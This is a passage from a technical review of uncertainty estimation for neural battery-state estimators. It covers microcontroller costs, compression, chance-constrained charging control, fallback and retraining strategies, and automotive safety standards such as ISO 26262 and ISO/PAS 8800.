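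A sparse Gaussian process replaces the training points with a smaller set of representative points. With 50 such points, the variance matrix takes 10 kB, but the estimator loses detail between them. In the simplest version, the variance falls to the noise level far from every representative point, so the intervals are narrowest for the most unfamiliar batteries. Better versions avoid this with little extra memory or computation.

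Lower precision is risky here because the variance is a small difference between large numbers. In the earlier example with one training cell, the formula subtracts 24.04 from 25 and leaves an epistemic variance of 0.96. A 1% error in the number subtracted changes the variance by about 25%, and a 5% overestimate makes it negative.

### Intervals that cost almost nothing

RoSIP-Batt's last layer computes SOH from 128 features. Each additional output, such as a quantile, needs 129 weights and about as many multiply-adds. Two quantiles add about 1 kB of memory and less than 0.001% to the computation. A mean-variance network needs one additional output, and an evidential network needs three.

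Simultaneous quantile regression can require more computation because the network receives the quantile level as an input. Each additional quantile requires rerunning every layer after that input. If the level enters at the first layer, three quantiles take three full passes. Adding the level just before the last layers can avoid most of the extra computation.

For split conformal prediction, the microcontroller stores only the half-width, a single 32-bit number. Separate half-widths for 12 combinations of temperature and age take 48 bytes. Adaptive conformal inference looks up each new half-width in the sorted calibration errors, which take about 400 bytes for 99 cells. Liu's similarity weighting needs all of the roughly 20,000 calibration errors, which take about 80 kB, and new weights for each battery.

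Orthonormal certificates can also flag unfamiliar batteries in the same pass. With 128 features and 128 certificates, they would take 66 kB of memory and 16,384 multiply-adds, far fewer than the network's own 139 million.

### QUTE and TCUQ

The most detailed measurements of uncertainty methods on microcontrollers come from image and sound classification. None involves a battery or a numerical estimate such as SOC, so they are better evidence of a method's memory use and running time than of how well it would work in a BMS.

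In *QUTE*, Ghanathe and Wilton (2024) gave one network several small output blocks and averaged their outputs to make the prediction. To make the blocks differ, training copies weights into them from temporary outputs at different depths of the network. The final version leaves out these temporary outputs. They tested it on two boards. The larger has a 216 MHz processor with 2 MB of flash and 512 kB of working memory. The smaller has an 80 MHz processor with 256 kB of flash and 64 kB of working memory, less than any of the automotive chips above.

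| Results on the small board | Spoken words: flash, time | Images: flash, time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 85 kB, 161 ms | 188 kB, 291 ms |
| QUTE | 93 kB, 173 ms | 201 kB, 298 ms |
| Deep ensemble of two | 111 kB, 321 ms | Did not fit |
| Early-exit ensemble | 158 kB, 376 ms | Did not fit |

An early-exit ensemble averages predictions from several depths of one network, and the extra layers at each exit made it the largest of the methods compared. For images, it exceeded the small board's memory by 270 kB, while the deep ensemble exceeded it by 1.9 kB. Ghanathe and Wilton did not test dropout on the hardware because, they argued, it needs a special module that is impractical on a microcontroller. However, ordinary software can generate the random numbers dropout needs, so the time taken by repeated passes seems a stronger objection.

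The larger board ran the plain image network, ResNet-8, in 58 ms. ResNet-8 needs about 12.5 million multiply-adds, so the board performed about 215 million per second. The budget's assumption of 200 million per second is therefore realistic for well-optimised code with 8-bit weights, and the measured file sizes suggest this network's weights were 8-bit.

QUTE uses few computing resources but loses some quality. On the image task, the negative log-likelihood was 0.523 for the plain network, 0.428 for QUTE and 0.365 for the deep ensemble, so QUTE achieved about 60% of the ensemble's improvement. On the much smaller speech network, QUTE and the ensemble were about equally good, at 0.202 and 0.205. Dropout made that network's score worse, at 0.279 against 0.233 for the plain version, because a tiny network has too few units to work well when dropout removes some. Dropout could also worsen the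 scores of the small battery networks that run fastest.

*TCUQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) uses no additional outputs. It keeps the network's last 16 or 20 results in memory and calculates a warning score from how much they change and the confidence of the latest one. On the small board, it took 201 kB and 298 ms for images, and 93 kB and 169 ms for spoken words. On the large board, working memory for the image network rose only from 78.5 to 81.0 kB. Deep and early-exit ensembles for images again did not fit on the small board.

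Two results give reason to treat these measurements with caution. TCUQ's flash sizes on the small board match QUTE's to the nearest kilobyte on all three tasks, although the two methods add different things to the network. Lamaakal and colleagues also report 96 ms for a deep ensemble on the large board, but a single network takes 58 ms there, so even an ensemble of two would take 117 ms.

TCUQ would also miss some of the most important errors in a BMS, such as a sensor offset that makes every SOC estimate 5 points too high, because consecutive estimates would still agree. Lamaakal and colleagues call its threshold conformal, but they set it without true values, at the level that the highest 10% of recent scores exceed, so it controls the rate of warnings rather than coverage. In a long cold spell, the threshold would rise with the scores until TCUQ again flagged about one estimate in ten,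 however wrong the estimates were.

### What compression does to the intervals

Engineers can reduce a network's memory to a quarter by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32, which allows 256 values per weight. RoSIP-Batt then takes 433 kB, and five copies take 2.2 MB, which fits on the 4 MB chip. Many processors also multiply 8-bit numbers faster. Chen and colleagues keep part of the attention calculation in 16 bits to preserve accuracy, but they do not report the accuracy or the uncertainty after the conversion.

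Rounding can affect the uncertainty more than the estimate. If an 8-bit output covers 0% to 100%, its steps are 0.39 points apart, which hardly matters for an SOC display. But if three ensemble members return 87.2%, 87.5% and 87.8%, rounding raises their variance from 0.06 to 0.10, which increases the apparent epistemic uncertainty by 70%. The engineer can prevent this by keeping the final outputs in 16 or 32 bits, which takes a few extra bytes. Rounded weights inside the network are harder to deal with, because they shift the estimate in the same direction every time the same readings occur.

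Some evidence suggests that 8 bits are too few for SOH estimation. Giazitzis and colleagues cite a comparison of compressed SOH networks in which errors were satisfactory for every format except the one that used 8 bits for both the weights and the intermediate results.

Giazitzis and colleagues used a different technique, network projection, which finds the combinations of a layer's outputs that vary most and discards the rest. They then retrained the smaller network briefly. Their SOH network shrank from 23.1 to 3.4 kB with no change in its average error of 0.0060. The root-mean-square error, however, rose from 0.0089 to 0.0130, so some large errors had become larger. A developer who checked only the average error would keep the old intervals, although the errors that the intervals have to cover had grown. (The SOC network's published size of 4.0 kB is hard to reconcile with its 7,653 remaining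 weights, which would take 31 kB in 32-bit form.)

The remedy is to calibrate after compression, setting the conformal half-width from the compressed network's errors on the calibration cells. The guarantee then applies to the network the BMS runs, which it would not if calibration came before compression.

### Sharing or distilling an ensemble

An ensemble with a shared backbone, like QUTE, computes the features once and repeats only the last layers. The same idea speeds up dropout. With dropout only before RoSIP-Batt's SOH output, 30 repetitions take about 4,000 multiply-adds instead of 4 billion. In both cases, the predictions can differ only in how the last layers use the features. If the backbone gives a cold cell the same features as a warm one, all the predictions share the resulting error.

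Distillation trains one network to reproduce the outputs of a whole ensemble. An SOH network with two outputs could learn the ensemble's mean and total variance, and the BMS would run it in a single pass. Because the ensemble supplies the target values, a developer could train on ordinary records from cars, without measured SOH. Those records would have to include cold readings for the distilled network to learn to return a wide distribution at −10 °C, as the three networks in the earlier example did together.

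How well distillation works depends on the size of the network. Ghanathe and Wilton tested HYDRA, in which several small output blocks on a shared backbone each learn to imitate one ensemble member. Its negative log-likelihood was as good as the ensemble's on the speech task (0.203) but worse than the plain network's on the image task (0.632 versus 0.523). They attribute the poor image result to output blocks that were too small to absorb what the ensemble had learned.

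### Moving slow estimates to the cloud

A BMS with a data connection can leave the computations that need the most processing to a server. SOH suits this well because it changes slowly. For each charge, a car would send 256 readings of voltage, current and temperature per cell. That is about 3 kB per cell, or 300 kB for 100 cells. The server could run a large ensemble and return a mean and a standard deviation for each cell, which take eight bytes per cell.

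Alamin and colleagues list the drawbacks of estimation in the cloud as latency, bandwidth, security risks and the need for a continuous connection. These are strong objections to estimating SOC in the cloud, and they rule it out for SOP, since a car in a tunnel still needs a power limit. They matter less for SOH. If a cell loses 0.02 percentage points per cycle and charges once a day, the stored value is only 0.6 points too high after a month without a connection. The cell degrades much faster after a knee, so the BMS should widen the SOH distribution as the stored value ages and keep its own simple SOH estimator.

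The server can also keep the intervals up to date. Alamin and colleagues describe updating a network in the field as difficult and resource-intensive, but a new conformal half-width fits in a four-byte message. A manufacturer could send it to the whole fleet after each yearly recalibration, without changing the estimator.

### Costs by method

The additional memory figures in the table are for the SOH output of RoSIP-Batt with 32-bit weights, with two exceptions. The Gaussian processes would replace the network, and the figure for the shared-backbone ensemble comes from QUTE on the small board.

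| Method | Passes | Additional memory | Uncertainty captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal half-width | 1 | 4 bytes | Average error on cells like the calibration cells |
| Mean-variance output | 1 | 0.5 kB | Scatter in the training data, as a bell curve |
| Two quantile outputs | 1 | 1 kB | Scatter in the training data, of any shape |
| Evidential outputs | 1 | 1.5 kB | Scatter, plus an epistemic value of arbitrary size |
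| Orthonormal certificates | 1 | 66 kB | Warning score for some unfamiliar readings |
| Distilled ensemble | 1 | 0.5 kB | The ensemble's total variance, where training covered the conditions |
| Shared-backbone ensemble | 1, plus small output blocks | 7–10% | Part of the epistemic uncertainty |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 30 | Almost none | Epistemic, with a size that depends on the dropout rate |
| Deep ensemble of five | 5 | 6.9 MB | Epistemic, plus scatter if each member outputs a variance |
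| Gaussian process, 200 points | 1 | 160 kB in total for the variance | Noise, plus distance from the training data up to a fixed limit |
| Gaussian process, 3,000 points | 1 | 36 MB in total for the variance | The same, with more detail |
| Sparse Gaussian process, 50 points | 1 | 10 kB in total for the variance | The same, with less detail |

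## How should a controller use the uncertainty?

A controller can use the uncertainty to act on a cautious bound instead of the estimate, or to keep the chance of breaking a limit below a chosen level. It can also switch to a simpler estimator, reduce power, or request recalibration or retraining. Most of the evidence for these uses comes from simulations, where a learned margin prevented most violations and slowed charging only modestly, but could fail when the battery's conditions changed.

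### Cautious bounds

As the second section showed, a controller should act on a quantile on the safe side of the estimate when one kind of error does more harm than the other. It should use a low quantile of SOC when discharging and a high one when charging. It should also use a low quantile of SOH for fast charging and a high quantile of resistance when setting power limits.

A cautious bound has no drawback when it leaves the decision unchanged. If the estimated SOC is 50% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the true value lies above 41% with 99.9% probability. A controller with a 10% cut-off keeps discharging whether it uses the estimate or the bound. The bound changes the decision only near the cut-off, as in the earlier example of a battery at 12%.

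### A chance constraint on the charging current

A chance constraint is a limit that must hold with at least a stated probability. For a charging current $I$, the cell model from the first section gives a terminal voltage of $V = OCV + RI$. Suppose the BMS knows the OCV but only has a distribution for the resistance, a bell curve with mean $\mu_R$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$. The voltage then has a mean of $OCV + \mu_R I$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_R I$. It stays below $V_{max}$ with probability $p$ if

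$$OCV + \mu_R I + z_p\,\sigma_R I \le V_{max} \quad\Rightarrow\quad I \le \frac{V_{max}-OCV}{\mu_R + z_p\,\sigma_R}$$

where $z_p$ is the number of standard deviations below which a bell curve has probability $p$. Take an OCV of 3.90 V, a limit of 4.20 V and an estimated resistance of 2.0 milliohms. The point estimate allows $0.30/0.002 = 150$ A, but at that current there is a 50% chance of exceeding the limit. For 99.9%, $z_p$ is 3.09. With a standard deviation of 0.2 milliohms, the controller must plan for 2.62 milliohms and can allow about 115 A.

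| Probability of respecting the limit | $\sigma_R$ = 0.2 milliohms | $\sigma_R$ = 0.1 milliohms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (point estimate) | 150 A | 150 A |
| 95% | 129 A | 139 A |
| 99% | 122 A | 134 A |
| 99.9% | 115 A | 130 A |
| 99.9%, any shape of distribution | 36 A | 58 A |

Halving the uncertainty is worth 15 A at the 99.9% level. The last row shows how much the result depends on the bell curve. Pozzi, Incremona and Toti (2025), in *Neural Network-Based Imitation Learning for Approximating Stochastic Battery Management Systems*, use a factor that holds for every distribution with the given mean and variance, $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. At 99.9% it is 31.6 instead of 3.09, which makes charging impractically slow. (Their printed formula multiplies this factor by the variance. It should be the standard deviation, since volts squared cannot be added to volts.)

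The OCV is uncertain too, because it depends on SOC. In an NMC cell, an SOC error of 1.7 points shifts the OCV by about 17 mV. If this error is independent of the error in the resistance, the two variances add, and the permitted current at 99.9% falls from 115 A to 108 A. Separate 99.9% bounds for each quantity would allow only 95 A. They are more cautious than necessary if the errors are independent, but they still give at least 99.8% if cold weather makes both estimates wrong at once.

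The number of cells also matters. If 100 cells in series have independent errors and each has a 99.9% chance of staying within the limit, the chance that at least one violates it is 10%. For the whole string to stay within the limit with 99.9% probability, each cell needs a probability of 99.999%, which reduces the current from 115 A to 105 A.

A BMS can measure terminal voltage, so it doesn't need a distribution to stop the current from rising once a cell reaches 4.20 V. The chance constraint is more useful for decisions made in advance, such as how much braking power the battery can accept over the next ten seconds.

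Model predictive control makes such decisions repeatedly. The controller uses a model to predict the next several steps, chooses the series of currents that minimizes its objective function within the limits, applies the first current and starts again. *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (2017) adds a Gaussian process that learns the model's errors. The controller carries the resulting mean and variance forward through the predicted steps and converts each chance constraint into an ordinary limit, as in the formula above.

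### Controllers that use a learned uncertainty

Kandel and Moura (2020), in *Safe Zero-Shot Model-Based Learning and Control*, tested a controller that starts with a randomly initialised network and learns a cell's behaviour while charging it. At each step, the controller compares the network's past predictions with what happened and computes an offset $r$ from the errors. It then requires

$$\hat{V} + r \le V_{max}$$

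for each of up to eight steps ahead. The offset allows for the worst error distribution within a certain distance of the observed errors. That distance is larger when there are few observations, so the controller is most cautious at the start.

In ten simulated charges of an LFP cell, the voltage exceeded the 3.6 V limit in 0.68% of time steps with the offset and 12.22% without it. The target was at most 2.5%, but one run with the offset reached 4.0%. The voltage in that run peaked at 3.769 V, slightly above the highest peak without the offset, so the offset did not reduce the worst violation. The offset lengthened the average charge from 20% to 80% SOC by about 4%, from 7.05 to 7.36 minutes.

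Chowdhury, Al-Wahaibi and Lu (2024), in *Adaptive Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Optimization of Battery Fast-Charging Protocols*, put a safety check between a learned charger and the battery. The charger, trained by trial and error, proposes a current. Gaussian processes predict the next temperature and voltage, and the check requires

$$\mu + \kappa\sigma \le \text{limit}$$

where $\kappa$ is a chosen number of standard deviations. If the proposed current fails, the controller applies the nearest current that passes.

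At a constant 25 °C, charging a simulated cell from 10% to 80% SOC took 16.8 minutes without the check, 18.8 minutes with it, and 22 minutes with an adaptive version. The unchecked charger broke the limits in almost every training run, so part of the extra time comes from obeying them.

In the second test, the ambient temperature rose from 10 °C to 36 °C while the cell aged. The Gaussian process trained at 10 °C no longer predicted the cell's temperature correctly, and the cell exceeded its 45 °C limit. The model's inputs included the cell's temperature and current but not the ambient temperature, so they could resemble the training data even though the cell was losing heat more slowly. This probably explains why the margin stayed too small.

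The adaptive version stayed within the limit because an additional Gaussian process learned the recent prediction errors and corrected the mean. The standard deviation still came from the original process, so the improvement was in the predictions rather than the uncertainty estimates.

Other controllers calculate a distribution but make little use of it. In *Health-Aware Charging of Li-Ion Batteries Using MPC and Bayesian Degradation Models*, Singh, Willems and colleagues (2025) model capacity loss probabilistically, but the controller's objective function uses only the expected SOH. Two batteries with the same expected SOH would get the same current even if one estimate were far less certain.

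Pozzi and colleagues represent uncertainty as an assumed spread of capacity and resistance across cells, rather than as an estimate a network learned about one battery. Their network learns to imitate the predictive controller, which is too slow to run in real time. *Accounting for the Effects of Probabilistic Uncertainty During Fast Charging* (Kim and Schaeffer, 2024) also calculates the effect of assumed uncertainties in the ambient temperature and 23 model parameters.

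The margin can also be learned without a distribution. *Learning Model Predictive Control Parameters via Bayesian Optimization for Battery Fast Charging* (2024) adjusts the distance the controller keeps from the voltage limit based on how earlier charges went. A margin learned this way suits the conditions of those charges and may be wrong for a colder or older battery.

Kandel and Moura, Chowdhury and colleagues, Singh and colleagues, and Pozzi and colleagues all tested their controllers on simulated cells. None ran the controller on a BMS microcontroller or charged a real battery with it. Kandel and Moura's controller tried 250,000 variations of the planned currents at each one-second step, which took 0.55 s in Matlab, so it would probably be far too slow on a microcontroller.

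### Falling back to a simpler estimator or lower power

A controller can use a warning score to trigger a preset response, but not in a chance constraint. For example, it can temporarily ignore the network and rely on coulomb counting or a Kalman filter. The fallback estimator has to run all the time, because if it started only after the warning, it would have no good initial value.

The fallback also needs a realistic uncertainty estimate. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Nonlinear Kalman Filters via Covariance Recalibration* (2024) addresses filters that underestimate their variance. The filter in its battery example starts with an SOH of 100% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and an SOC of 80% and a standard deviation of 20 points. Ford's replacement battery controllers, described earlier, also started at 100% SOH but had no such allowance for error.

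If the network's estimate is 66% and the filter's is 60%, the power limit may jump when the controller switches between them, perhaps while the driver is overtaking. The controller can avoid this by changing the limit gradually. It also needs separate thresholds for leaving and returning to the network, such as standard deviations of 4 and 2 percentage points, so that it does not switch back and forth when the uncertainty hovers around one value.

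Reducing power is usually better than shutting down. Wang (2026), in *Repair-before-veto control for safe lithium-ion fast charging*, simulated a charger under nine combinations of ambient temperature and cooling performance, without telling it which one applied. At each 15-second step, the charger calculates how much room remains before the voltage, temperature and plating limits. It takes the smallest of these, $e$, as a fraction of a reference scale, and multiplies the current by

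$$1 + 1.6\,e$$

so a value of −0.1 cuts the current by 16%. It completed all nine charges within the 45 °C limit. A conventional fixed charging current overheated the cell in five of the nine conditions, and a controller that stopped at any limit never finished a charge.

Wang's charger was also 37.9% faster than the fastest fixed current that was safe in all nine conditions. This difference shows how much charging speed a worst-case margin sacrifices, and how much a controller can recover by reacting to measurements instead. But the charger uses the potential at which lithium plates, which an ordinary car cannot measure. Its internal temperature limit was only 0.15 °C below the safety limit, so a sensor that read 0.5 °C too low could let the cell overheat.

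### Requesting a recalibration or retraining

When an interval is wide, the BMS can also request better data. For SOC, it can prompt the driver to charge fully or wait for a long rest. For SOH, it can request a capacity test at a workshop. A test is worthwhile mainly when its result could change a decision. If the SOH interval is 88% to 94% and the controller changes the charging current only below 80% SOH, it can postpone the test.

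Retraining goes further because it changes the estimator itself. In *Active-learning-driven error control for data-driven state of charge estimation*, Xue, Du and colleagues (2025) studied when to retrain. They aged 3 Ah cells with a nickel cobalt aluminium electrode, discharging some on a standard driving profile, and used an LSTM to estimate SOC during charging. Training the LSTM on a single cycle worked well at first, but the error grew as the cells aged.

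A Gaussian process supplied another SOC estimate, and the trigger was the disagreement between the two:

$$\rho = \bigl|\widehat{SOC}_{LSTM} - \widehat{SOC}_{GP}\bigr|$$

When it exceeded a threshold in three consecutive samples, Xue and colleagues retrained the LSTM on a new cycle with known SOC. With a threshold of 0.015, or 1.5 points of SOC, four retrainings over the cells' life kept the average error below 1.5%. The average error in the worst cycle stayed below 2%. They compared the disagreement with three other signals:

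| Signal | Correlation with the error, at three thresholds | Without retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between models | 0.91, 0.98, 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Distance from the training inputs | 0.84, 0.87, 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Gaussian process variance | 0.45, 0.47, 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Bayesian network variance | 0.11, 0.53, 0.63 | 0.89 |

Every signal correlates strongly with the error in the last column because both rise with age. A simple count of cycles would probably correlate strongly too. The middle column is a harder test because each retraining resets the error. In that column, the disagreement between models was clearly the best signal, with a correlation of 0.91 at the threshold that needed four retrainings. The variances computed by the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network were much less reliable.

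The result is promising, but the tests were limited. The LSTM estimated SOC only during charging, which followed the same protocol in every cycle, so the driving profile affected how the cells aged but not the readings the network received. Xue and colleagues analysed the data afterwards rather than running the method on a BMS, and they had no data on changing temperatures or balancing between cells. On a public set of fast-charged LFP cells, three retrainings kept the error below 4%.

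They also found that simple rules, such as retraining after a fixed amount of discharged charge, limited the largest errors. For cars that visit a workshop every year, annual retraining might work nearly as well as a trigger. Xue and colleagues suggest using workshop sensors to collect the new training data during a deep charge at a service visit, which would also provide the true values that the BMS lacks. After each retraining, the engineer has to set the uncertainty intervals again, because the old ones describe the errors of the old network.

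### The price of caution

In the current example, the 99.9% constraint lowers the charging current from 150 A to 115 A, so the same charge takes 31% longer while this limit applies. If better data halve the uncertainty, it takes 15% longer. For SOC, suppose the standard deviation is 3 points and the controller stays 1.34 standard deviations away from both the lower and upper limits, as the ten-to-one cost ratio requires. The battery then loses 8 points of its usable range.

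ESS News' *Why battery operators can't afford to misjudge charge levels* reports estimates from a white paper by Powin, a storage developer, and Tierra Climate, a battery optimisation company. They estimated that usable capacity in LFP grid batteries in the Texas market fell by 1.2% for every 1% of SOC error. At that rate, a 100 MWh battery with a 5% error loses 6 MWh of usable capacity.

The revenue lost to error depends on how the owner uses the battery. Each 1% of error reduced revenue by nearly 1% for batteries that mainly buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive, because they use almost the full range. The reduction was 0.20% for batteries that mainly provide grid support services. Overestimates cost more than underestimates, since an operator that cannot deliver promised energy may have to buy it on the market and pay a penalty.

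Both companies have a commercial interest in these figures. The white paper recommends cell-level monitoring and better estimation algorithms, which would increase demand for advanced battery systems and services. The 1.2% is at least plausible, because a margin equal to the error would reduce the usable range by 2 points per point of error if kept at both ends, or by 1 point if kept at only one.

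### Errors that last

A 99.9% chance constraint applied at each second allows very different patterns of violation, depending on how long the errors last. If the errors were independent from second to second, 83% of half-hour charges would break the limit at least once, but only for a second at a time. If each battery's resistance error stayed the same, one battery in a thousand would break the limit throughout every charge, and the others never would. Lasting errors are more realistic and do more damage to the affected battery.

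Smoothing does not remove constant errors. *Filter-Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Battery Fast Charging* (2026) feeds noisy SOH estimates to a learned charger after smoothing them with a moving average that gives each new value a weight of 2%. This reduces independent noise from 5 points to about 0.5 points, but a constant error of 5 points would stay at 5 points. The main simulation did not test this case because it used noise that averages zero and treated SOC as accurately known.

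Martin and colleagues handle lasting errors better by tracking the sensor's known bias separately from its random noise. Their 95% interval is the estimate plus the accumulated bias, plus or minus two standard deviations. An interval based on the random noise alone would soon miss the true value, because the accumulated bias grows much faster than the accumulated noise. The correction works only if the engineer knows the bias, and nobody knows the bias in a network's errors on an unfamiliar battery.

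### The controller changes its own data

A cautious controller can prevent the estimator from learning. The BMS can estimate resistance from the change in voltage when the current changes, so with 2 mV of voltage noise, the uncertainty is 0.02 milliohms after a 100 A step but 0.2 milliohms after a 10 A step. If the controller responds to uncertainty by keeping the current low and steady, the uncertainty stays high and so does the margin. Chowdhury and colleagues had a similar problem, because the currents set by their controller varied too little for their adaptive Gaussian process to produce a useful variance.

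A new controller also takes the battery into states that are missing from the old data. A small mistake by Pozzi and colleagues' network could take the battery into an unfamiliar state, where the network could then make a larger mistake. To prevent this, they let the network control simulated batteries during training and recorded what the original controller would have done in the states the batteries reached. They then added these examples to the training data and repeated the process. When the charging protocol changes, an estimator's calibration data similarly need examples from the states that the new protocol reaches.

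Choosing batteries by their estimates introduces another bias. Suppose a grid operator has ten batteries, all at 50% SOC, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the operator always dispatches the battery with the highest estimate, that estimate will be 4.6 points too high on average. Intervals that contain the true SOC for 90% of all batteries will contain it for fewer than 90% of the ones the operator picks.

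### When a fixed margin is safer

An interval that is too narrow can do more harm than a crude fixed margin, because the controller raises the current when the estimate appears more certain. In the charging example, suppose the estimator reports a standard deviation of 0.1 milliohms but the true figure is 0.2. The controller allows 130 A, and the chance of exceeding 4.20 V is 6.1% instead of the intended 0.1%. If the cell has aged and its resistance is 2.5 milliohms, 130 A takes it to 4.225 V, whereas a fixed limit of 115 A would have kept it at 4.19 V.

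As shown earlier, intervals often lose coverage under just such a shift. A sensible precaution is to let the learned uncertainty lower the current but not raise it above a fixed limit:

$$I = \min(I_{fixed},\, I_{learned})$$

This rule reduces charging speed somewhat, because it limits a battery to 115 A even when the resistance really is well known. The engineer can raise the fixed limit as evidence builds that the intervals hold for cold and aged batteries. But the limit has to be safe without relying on the learned estimator, or it does not protect against the estimator's mistakes.

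### What the safety standards ask

ISO 26262 is the functional-safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions in these systems. The manufacturer rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how well people could avoid it. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D, which sets how rigorous the design and testing must be, with D the strictest. The manufacturer also sets a safety goal, such as preventing an overcharge that could start a fire.

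ISO 26262 sets hourly failure targets for random hardware faults, such as a component that breaks at an unpredictable time. For level D, the rate must be below $10^{-8}$ per hour. A network's wrong estimate is a systematic fault, because the same readings and weights produce the same error in every car. The standard sets no hourly rate for systematic faults and relies on disciplined development, testing and safety mechanisms to control them. Comparing a 1% miss rate with $10^{-8}$ per hour would therefore be a mistake, although 1% is clearly not small for a safety function.

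Most trained networks return the same output for the same input, but engineers can't check every combination of readings, so they may not discover which ones lead to a dangerous estimate. *AI and battery management systems*, a trade-magazine article by Donaldson, contrasts AI with conventional safety software on the grounds that the conventional software always produces the same outputs from the same inputs. It mentions combining AI with rule-based systems as a safety net.

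ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the intended function is inadequate for the situation. It mainly addresses driver assistance and automated driving, but the reasoning also applies to an SOC network that works as designed and gives wrong estimates at −20 °C. The manufacturer has to look for such triggering conditions, reduce the risk they create, and test both known and unknown situations. A warning for unfamiliar readings can be one countermeasure, provided tests show how often it misses a dangerous error and that the fallback responds in time.

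ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both approaches to AI components in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements specific to the component, training and test data suited to its intended use, and monitoring after release. The manufacturer must also argue, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Coverage reported separately for each temperature and age band would be useful evidence.

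Coverage of 95% or 99% isn't enough on its own to meet a safety goal. Coverage is an average that may not hold in new conditions. Even where it holds, a 99% bound could be wrong every day for the same 1,000 cars in a fleet of 100,000. Coverage also doesn't limit how far the true value can fall outside the interval. Testing can't easily show that an estimator is safe enough either. If the goal for the estimator were at most $10^{-8}$ dangerous errors per hour, a developer would need 300 million hours of representative use without a dangerous error to show with 95% confidence that it was met.

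Manufacturers can avoid placing this burden on the network because ISO 26262 allows them to divide a safety requirement between sufficiently independent parts. A separate monitor of cell voltage and temperature can take on the full level D requirement for preventing overcharge. The learned estimator can then improve range and charging speed without being the last protection against a fire. Such a monitor cannot detect lithium plating, so protecting against it requires a conservative current limit for each temperature, set for the worst SOC and age the battery could plausibly have.
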